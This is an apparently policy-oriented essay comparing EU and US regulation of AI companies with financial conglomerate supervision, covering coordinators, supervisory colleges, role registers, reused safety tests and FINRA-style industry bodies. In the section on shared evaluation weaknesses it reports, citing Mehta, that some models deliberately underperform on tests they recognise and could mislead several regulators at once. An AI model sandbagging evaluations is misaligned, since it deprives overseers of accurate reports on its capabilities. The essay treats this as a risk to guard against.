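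### A coordinator chosen by rule

An AI company in the EU may face three lead authorities at once: the AI Office under the AI Act, the Irish Data Protection Commission under the GDPR, and the Commission's DSA officials. A coordinator like the one in the Financial Conglomerates Directive would gather information from all three, share it among them and plan joint work, while each authority kept its own powers.

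AI firms would need a new rule for choosing the coordinator. When an unregulated holding company owns both a bank and an insurer, supervisors can use balance sheets to see which sector is larger, but they have no comparable measure for training a model and running a search engine. The AI Office could coordinate for any company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk, because a fault in the model can reappear in every product built on it. For other AI companies, the lead data protection authority could coordinate, since most of them handle personal data. A fixed rule would also make it harder for a company to change its coordinator, as OpenAI changed its lead data protection authority during the Italian investigation.

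The independence of data protection authorities limits what a coordinator could do. In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, 2010), the CJEU held that Germany had breached EU law by placing such authorities under state oversight. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it could not instruct the Irish authority or delay its decisions. But the coordinator of a financial conglomerate does not command the other supervisors either. A coordinator for AI firms could call meetings, ask for answers and record who was handling which harm without compromising the Irish authority's independence, as long as that authority remained free to reject its advice.

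A lead authority can also be wrong, and its mistakes matter more when others rely on it, as European supervisors relied on AIG's American supervisor. Data protection law partly addresses this problem. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, a non-lead authority can, in exceptional circumstances, order urgent measures in its own country for up to three months. The AI Act could let Dutch officials restrict a dangerous chatbot in the same way while the AI Office considers their request. But up to 27 authorities could then issue temporary bans over a fault that the AI Office considers minor.

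A further danger is that a government might misuse the coordinator. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a public clearing house for safety reports from AI laboratories, but warns that a government could use it to monitor laboratories' capabilities, demand backdoors or punish those that had lost political favour. Mehta's suggested protections include legal limits on how officials use the reports, an oversight board with seats for civil society, and an expiry date after which the arrangement lapses unless legislators renew it. The EU's restrictions on reusing evidence serve some of the same purposes, which is a reason to amend them carefully.

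### A view of the whole group

A financial supervisor may lack the power to question a group's companies that have no financial licence. AI regulators have a similar problem when a parent company trains the model, a subsidiary runs the chatbot and a sister company owns the social network that spreads the chatbot's output.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should regulate large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. They compare banks with drug manufacturers. What a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine riskier, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

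Some of the dangers they describe do not belong to any single model:

- Thieves steal a valuable training method that the developer guarded poorly.
- An employee sabotages the company's internal safety systems.
- The company quietly abolishes an internal safety check.
- A highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons works with a weaker model that does.

Their sample trigger would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They consider spending a more stable threshold than training computation. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, was much smaller than o1 but outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. They also reject triggers based on dangerous behaviour, because a company could avoid coverage by not looking for it.

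A spending trigger would identify the responsible firm before anyone settled whether its product was a search engine or a platform. But it would miss a small firm that retrains a downloadable model to produce nude images. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's publication, likewise says that smaller companies' applications of large models could pose major risks in areas such as critical infrastructure. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose to replace every other kind of AI law, and their paper leaves open which duties the covered companies should have. Entity-based rules would therefore need to supplement duties attached to products and uses.

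Besides segregation and inclusion, Ehrentraud and colleagues consider restriction, which bars a group from combining certain businesses. They write about financial stability, but each option has a counterpart in AI.

| Option | In finance | Possible counterpart for AI | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | American law keeps banks out of most commercial business | A developer of the most advanced models may not own a large social network | It would also prevent useful combinations |
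| Segregation | A separate holding company contains the financial business | The model developer has its own managers and deals with the group's platform as it would with an outside customer | A separate safety team may learn less about how people use the product |
| Inclusion | The parent has duties for the whole group | The parent answers for the model, the chatbot and the platform together | Supervisors must understand a much larger business |

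Ehrentraud and colleagues think restriction would remove most of the risk but is too intrusive, so they do not develop it. In the Grok case, restriction would have barred one group from owning both xAI and X. Segregation would have allowed common ownership but made the boundary between the two easier to inspect. Segregation might not have made the images less likely, because xAI could still have supplied X with a poorly protected model. Inclusion fits the case better because the parent could not have treated the model and the platform as separate problems. The AI Act's same-developer rule is already a step toward inclusion, but it does not cover the group's GDPR duties.

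### A duty on authorities to share information

Supervisors of a financial conglomerate must share essential information with each other without waiting for a request. AI supervisors could start with a duty to alert one another. If DSA officials found that bots shared on the example company's service were producing nude images of real people, they would have to tell the AI Office which product was involved, what harm they suspected and how serious it seemed. The AI Office would then request the evidence under its own powers instead of receiving the company's documents from the DSA officials, which would respect the EU's limits on reusing evidence. Alerts would no longer depend on an official choosing to send them.

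A duty to alert other authorities would also have to require them to reply. The Texas insurance regulator warned AIG's federal supervisor about the group's securities lending, but no action followed. An authority that receives an alert about a dangerous chatbot should have to reply within a fixed time that it is acting, that it disagrees, or that the matter is outside its powers. If every authority replied that the matter was outside its powers, this would reveal a gap in supervision before someone was hurt.

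Sharing findings about AI models carries risks that financial supervisors seldom face. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) points out that tests of advanced models will produce findings that are national security assets. One example is a method for making a model help with a cyberattack. If every national authority received it, any of them could leak it. The alert could therefore reveal that a serious fault exists, while only a few technical staff received the details.

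Companies may also disclose less in informal talks, like those that led several of them to drop plans to train on private messages, if they expect every conversation to reach the AI Office. Limiting the duty to suspected serious harm would protect much of this early negotiation, but milder warnings would go unshared.

### A standing college

Authorities already meet in the AI Board, the DMA High-Level Group and Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but these bodies mostly discuss laws and common topics. A supervisory college in finance deals with a single financial group, and its members compare what they know about that group's managers, subsidiaries and weaknesses.

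A college for OpenAI might include the AI Office, the Commission's DSA officials, the Irish data protection and media authorities, and a rotating representative of other national authorities. British regulators and financial supervisors could attend for matters that concern them. Before OpenAI's first DSA risk assessment arrived, the college could agree which authority would examine the ordinary chat function. It could also compare the company's descriptions of ChatGPT, as far as the limits on sharing information allow. INSEAD Knowledge argues more generally that international cooperation is needed to stop technology companies from exploiting differences between jurisdictions.

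Because the most advanced developers are few, separate colleges for them would be affordable. These colleges would still have the weaknesses of financial colleges, including unwilling members and groups too large for frank discussion. If members had no duty to share information, or no one had to act on it, a college could add another meeting without improving supervision.

### Continuous supervision

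A supervisory college still depends on the information its members can get. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, proposes that governments supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computation threshold, unless the company accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. If they saw a serious risk, they could require changes, delay a product or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

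Wills argues for supervision because AI technology changes quickly, so detailed rules may soon become outdated, and because the companies know much more than the government. Supervisors with regular access could learn as the technology develops and postpone heavy rules until the evidence justified them. They would also see models that a company uses only internally. However, supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily, and close contact with companies may make them too deferential. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's full paper, therefore supports supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal justifies the risk of giving officials such discretion.

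Financial supervisors have some experience with these problems. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Regulators can rotate these staff between firms and make them wait before taking a job with one. Neither measure removes the pay gap between regulators and firms, which is especially large in AI.

In the EU, standing access would also fit badly with the rule that requests for information must state their purpose. A supervisor who attends safety meetings every week learns things that no one knew to request. The law would have to settle in advance whether the AI Office could use this knowledge in a case or share it with the data protection authority. Otherwise the company's lawyers would attend every meeting, and the access would achieve little.

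In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, find that this plan lacks three features of bank supervision: banks do not pay their supervisors directly, supervisors have a known series of increasingly severe measures, and the most severe of these is a power to stop something. An evaluator who can only look and publish is closer to an auditor than to a supervisor.

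One proposal would have laboratories pay into a common fund run by an independent body, whose staff could block actions on a short published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. A contract could create this power before legislation does, but it would bind only the companies that sign it, and a company might negotiate a list that never applies.

Even a full set of powers does not guarantee effective supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in 2023. Its supervisor, FINMA, had expressed concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the most severe ones. Continuous access would have helped the AI Office see a problem in the Grok safety team's staffing, but someone would still have had to decide that two or three people were too few.

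### A declared register of the firm's roles

BaFin classified Wirecard's parent as a technology company, and the European Central Bank later cited that classification as a fact. A register of an AI firm's roles would make such labels visible to every authority at once. For each function of a product, the company would state its claimed role under each law, the legal entity responsible and the evidence on which it relied. An extract for the example company might look like this:

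| Function | Role claimed | Legal entity | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing photographs of people | Provider, AI Act | Californian parent | Test A |
| The same function | Controller, GDPR | Irish subsidiary | Test A |
| Public gallery of edited images | Hosting service, DSA | Irish subsidiary | Test A |
| Long conversations without a web search | None under the DSA | None under the DSA | None under the DSA |

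The last row would show the Commission that the company had left ordinary conversations out of its DSA assessment. The first three rows would show that all the company's claims about nude images rely on one test. At present, an official might need three files to discover this.

The closest published proposal is the "governance map" of Rosenbacke and colleagues. A laboratory would publish who can stop a training run or a release, who can override that person, and which body must be told about an override. The proposal also calls for a named decision owner, a date, a measurable number and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop. A laboratory could publish the map alone, without revealing how its models work.

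Their map covers power inside the firm, while the register covers the firm's roles under different laws. An official would need both to find the person behind a decision. Starting with the Irish subsidiary, which is responsible under the DSA, the official would use the register to find the parent that designed the model and the map to find the manager who approved the release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues support their small first step by examining fifty older mechanisms of control, and they find that almost all began as a single rule at a single point. This shows that modest beginnings can grow, but not how often they do, because a list of established mechanisms leaves out the rules that never became established.

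A register could also repeat the Wirecard mistake if officials treated an entry as settled. Each entry should therefore remain a claim that any authority can reject, and the company should have to date and explain every change. Fining a company for a wrong legal label such as "host" would be unfair because such labels are open to argument. It would be better to penalize false statements of fact, such as a claim that a function never searches the web. A company could still write entries so vague that they exclude nothing, and officials would discover this only by trying the product.

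### One safety test shown to three authorities

Suppose the company runs Test A once to see whether users can get nude images of real people past its filters. It gives the result to the AI Office as evidence of adequate safeguards, includes it in the impact assessment that the Irish data protection authority may read, and cites it in its DSA risk assessment. Three authorities now have reassuring files based on the same test, so if it used only English prompts, all three files have the same weakness.

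When a bank invests its capital in an insurer, each firm's supervisor counts the same money, though it can absorb a loss only once. Similarly, each of the three authorities may count the other two as independent checks when all three depend on the same work.

The following figures are illustrative and not measured. Suppose each check misses a dangerous flaw one time in ten.

| How the authorities check | Chance that all three miss the flaw |
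|---|---|
| Three independent tests | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three tests with a small shared weakness | About 1 in 50 |
| One test used three times | 1 in 10 |

The first result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. In the middle row, a fifth of each check's misses come from a shared weakness, such as the same list of prompts. That weakness defeats all three checks at once in 2 percent of cases, and the rare cases in which all three fail separately add little to the total. This small overlap makes a joint failure about twenty times as likely as it would be with independent checks.

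Separately commissioned tests may also share a weakness. Mehta lists common evaluation suites among the ways risk can build up across laboratories, and notes that some models deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. A model that recognises all three tests could mislead all three authorities, even if different people designed the tests.

The comparison with capital is limited because evidence can be reused, while money that covers one loss is gone. Three reviews of Test A are worth more than one, since a data protection specialist may notice a problem that an AI engineer overlooked. It would also be wasteful to make a company repeat an expensive test just to put a different name on the report. But agreement between three reviewers should not count as three separate confirmations, because they all relied on the same test.

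As a counterpart to the group capital calculation, authorities could label each test, record who relied on it, and ask what evidence would remain if it proved faulty. If none would remain, at least one authority should commission a different test. The register would make this check quick, and the coordinator could decide who pays for the new test.

### Why safety does not add up like capital

Mehta goes further and proposes numbers that could play a part similar to capital ratios for AI systems that laboratories use internally. One of them, cumulative red-team hours, counts the time that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave:

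*Credited hours = hours worked × independence weight × access weight, added up over all testers.*

Mehta's placeholder scale gives testers an access weight of 1.0 if they have full access to the model's internals and 0.2 if they can only send it prompts. If the company's own staff spend 1,000 hours with full access and have an assumed independence weight of 0.3, they contribute 300 credited hours. Fully independent outsiders who spend 500 hours sending prompts contribute 100, for a total of 400. If three authorities each added the same 400 hours to a common record, the record would show 1,200. Mehta would discount hours spent on areas that other testers have already exhausted, which is the closest parallel in the proposal to removing capital counted twice.

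A second measure, effective compute-at-risk, multiplies a model's training computation by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A system with a higher score would need more testing and stricter controls, much as a bank needs more capital for riskier loans.

The Council on Foreign Relations article states the objection: "There is no settled science of frontier assessment." Tests become too easy, results omit their uncertainty, and certificates soon go out of date because the models change. A company could also raise its credited hours by paying many people to ask similar questions. Banks have similarly exploited their own risk models, and in response the Basel III international banking standards added a floor that limits how far those models can lower a bank's requirements.

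Mehta accepts that AI differs from finance in several other ways. Accountants can check a balance sheet, but no accounting identity connects a model's abilities with its dangers. Investors do not continually reprice a laboratory's safety as they reprice a bank's debt. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles take years, and no institution can restore safety after a harmful system has spread in the way a central bank can lend to a bank in trouble. Mehta therefore proposes calibrating the measures in trials, which could possibly disprove them. The measures might show where testing was thin, but they would be unsafe as a pass mark because a high total could hide the fact that nobody had tested for harm to a despairing user.

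The other devices may still carry over. Even without a common unit of safety, an authority can discover that a company has named the wrong subsidiary or relied on the same test three times.

### An industry body under public supervision

American proposals have focused on a single body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind to vet AI models with input from the industry.

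*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for a FINRA-style body for AI. Membership would be compulsory for developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. Staff would examine companies throughout each model's life, including models for internal use. If the body failed to produce a rule, the government supervisor could write it. A levy on providers of computing power would fund the body, so no single laboratory could threaten its budget.

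Thomas sees two advantages in the proposed body over an ordinary agency. It could pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress does not normally allow for civil servants. A president would also have less control over its board than over the heads of independent agencies, whom presidents can dismiss under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. An earlier article in Lawfare, which also published Thomas's proposal, describes AI risk as a collective action problem that no single company can solve. Compulsory membership addresses this because it binds a company's rivals too. *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that industry bodies will become a main form of American AI governance because court decisions have weakened federal agencies and policy changes with each administration.

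The industry would still supply the money and much of the expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their evaluators with the issuers of securities that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. It recommends that money from outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" means, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. The White House accord is more open to this objection because each company hires its own auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have also set a January date for board reviews.

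Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts industry bodies as one part of AI regulation but warns against rules that entrench a few companies at the public's expense. Industry bodies can also lose their independence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts how Congress expanded the SEC's control over FINRA's predecessor and other private regulators in 1975, after gaps in their performance, and how authority over them gradually moved to the SEC. The same might happen to an AI body, which would weaken the protection from political control that Thomas expects.

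Private rule-making also raises a constitutional question. Thomas explains that a private body's rules cannot take effect without government approval. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier finds existing government systems unsuited to detecting the main risks or judging the laboratories' safeguards. If the government cannot assess the rules, it may approve them as a formality.

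For one firm with several roles, the proposal would settle who examines catastrophic risk but little else. Other authorities would remain responsible for privacy, discrimination and the protection of users in despair. Thomas also looks forward to countries recognising each other's tests of their own companies' models. That would spare companies repeated examinations, but other countries would then rely on the home country's test. A European authority that accepted an American certificate without checking it would be in the same position as the French authority that accepted AIG's American supervision in 2007.

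### Overlap as insurance

If relying on one authority is dangerous, the overlap between EU laws may be worth keeping. The political scientist Martin Landau made the general argument in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Administrative reformers treated duplication as waste, but engineers add spare parts on purpose. If the parts fail independently, each spare cuts the chance of total failure by a large factor and adds only its own cost. The calculation for three independent tests uses the same logic.

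The Grok case gives the argument some support, because British data protection law applied to private exchanges that Ofcom could not investigate. Merging Ofcom's powers with the data protection regulator's and keeping only Ofcom's definitions would have removed this second way to investigate them.

Overlapping authority protects against one regulator's failure only if the regulators check the same harm. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi observe that agencies with shared authority often handle different parts of a larger problem instead of duplicating each other. The AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA all bear on a nude image of a real person on a large platform, so if one authority fails, two others remain. In the case of the despairing user whose chatbot never searches the web, the same three laws leave large parts of the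 harm uncovered, so the number of regulators does not show how well a harm is covered.

Several authorities can also make each other careless. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper by the political scientist Scott Sagan on guards at nuclear sites, identifies three ways extra protection can backfire. A single cause may defeat every layer, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. AI regulation is vulnerable to all three. Authorities may rely on the same faulty test, each may wait for another to open a case, and a company may release a product sooner because three regulators have seen its file.

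More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose, again for illustration, that three independent authorities each wrongly object to a safe product one time in twenty, and that any one of them can block it. The chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.95³, or about one in seven. Such objections can also delay safety improvements, for example when a new filter has to read conversations that a data protection authority does not want it to read. False alarms do less harm if an objection first leads to questions and a joint deadline, and only an authority with evidence of serious danger can stop the product immediately.

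Merging all the authorities would avoid these disagreements, but it would also remove the second opinion and, in the EU, conflict with the independence of data protection authorities. Freeman and Rossi prefer to keep shared authority and improve it through consultation, formal agreements and joint rules. One of their examples is the joint car standards issued in 2010 by two American agencies, one responsible for fuel economy and the other for greenhouse gas emissions. Manufacturers received a coordinated set of requirements, and neither agency gave up its powers. Such rules suit duties that a company can plan for, such as age checks or the contents of a risk assessment. They help less in an investigation, where each authority still needs enough evidence of its own to notice when the others are wrong.
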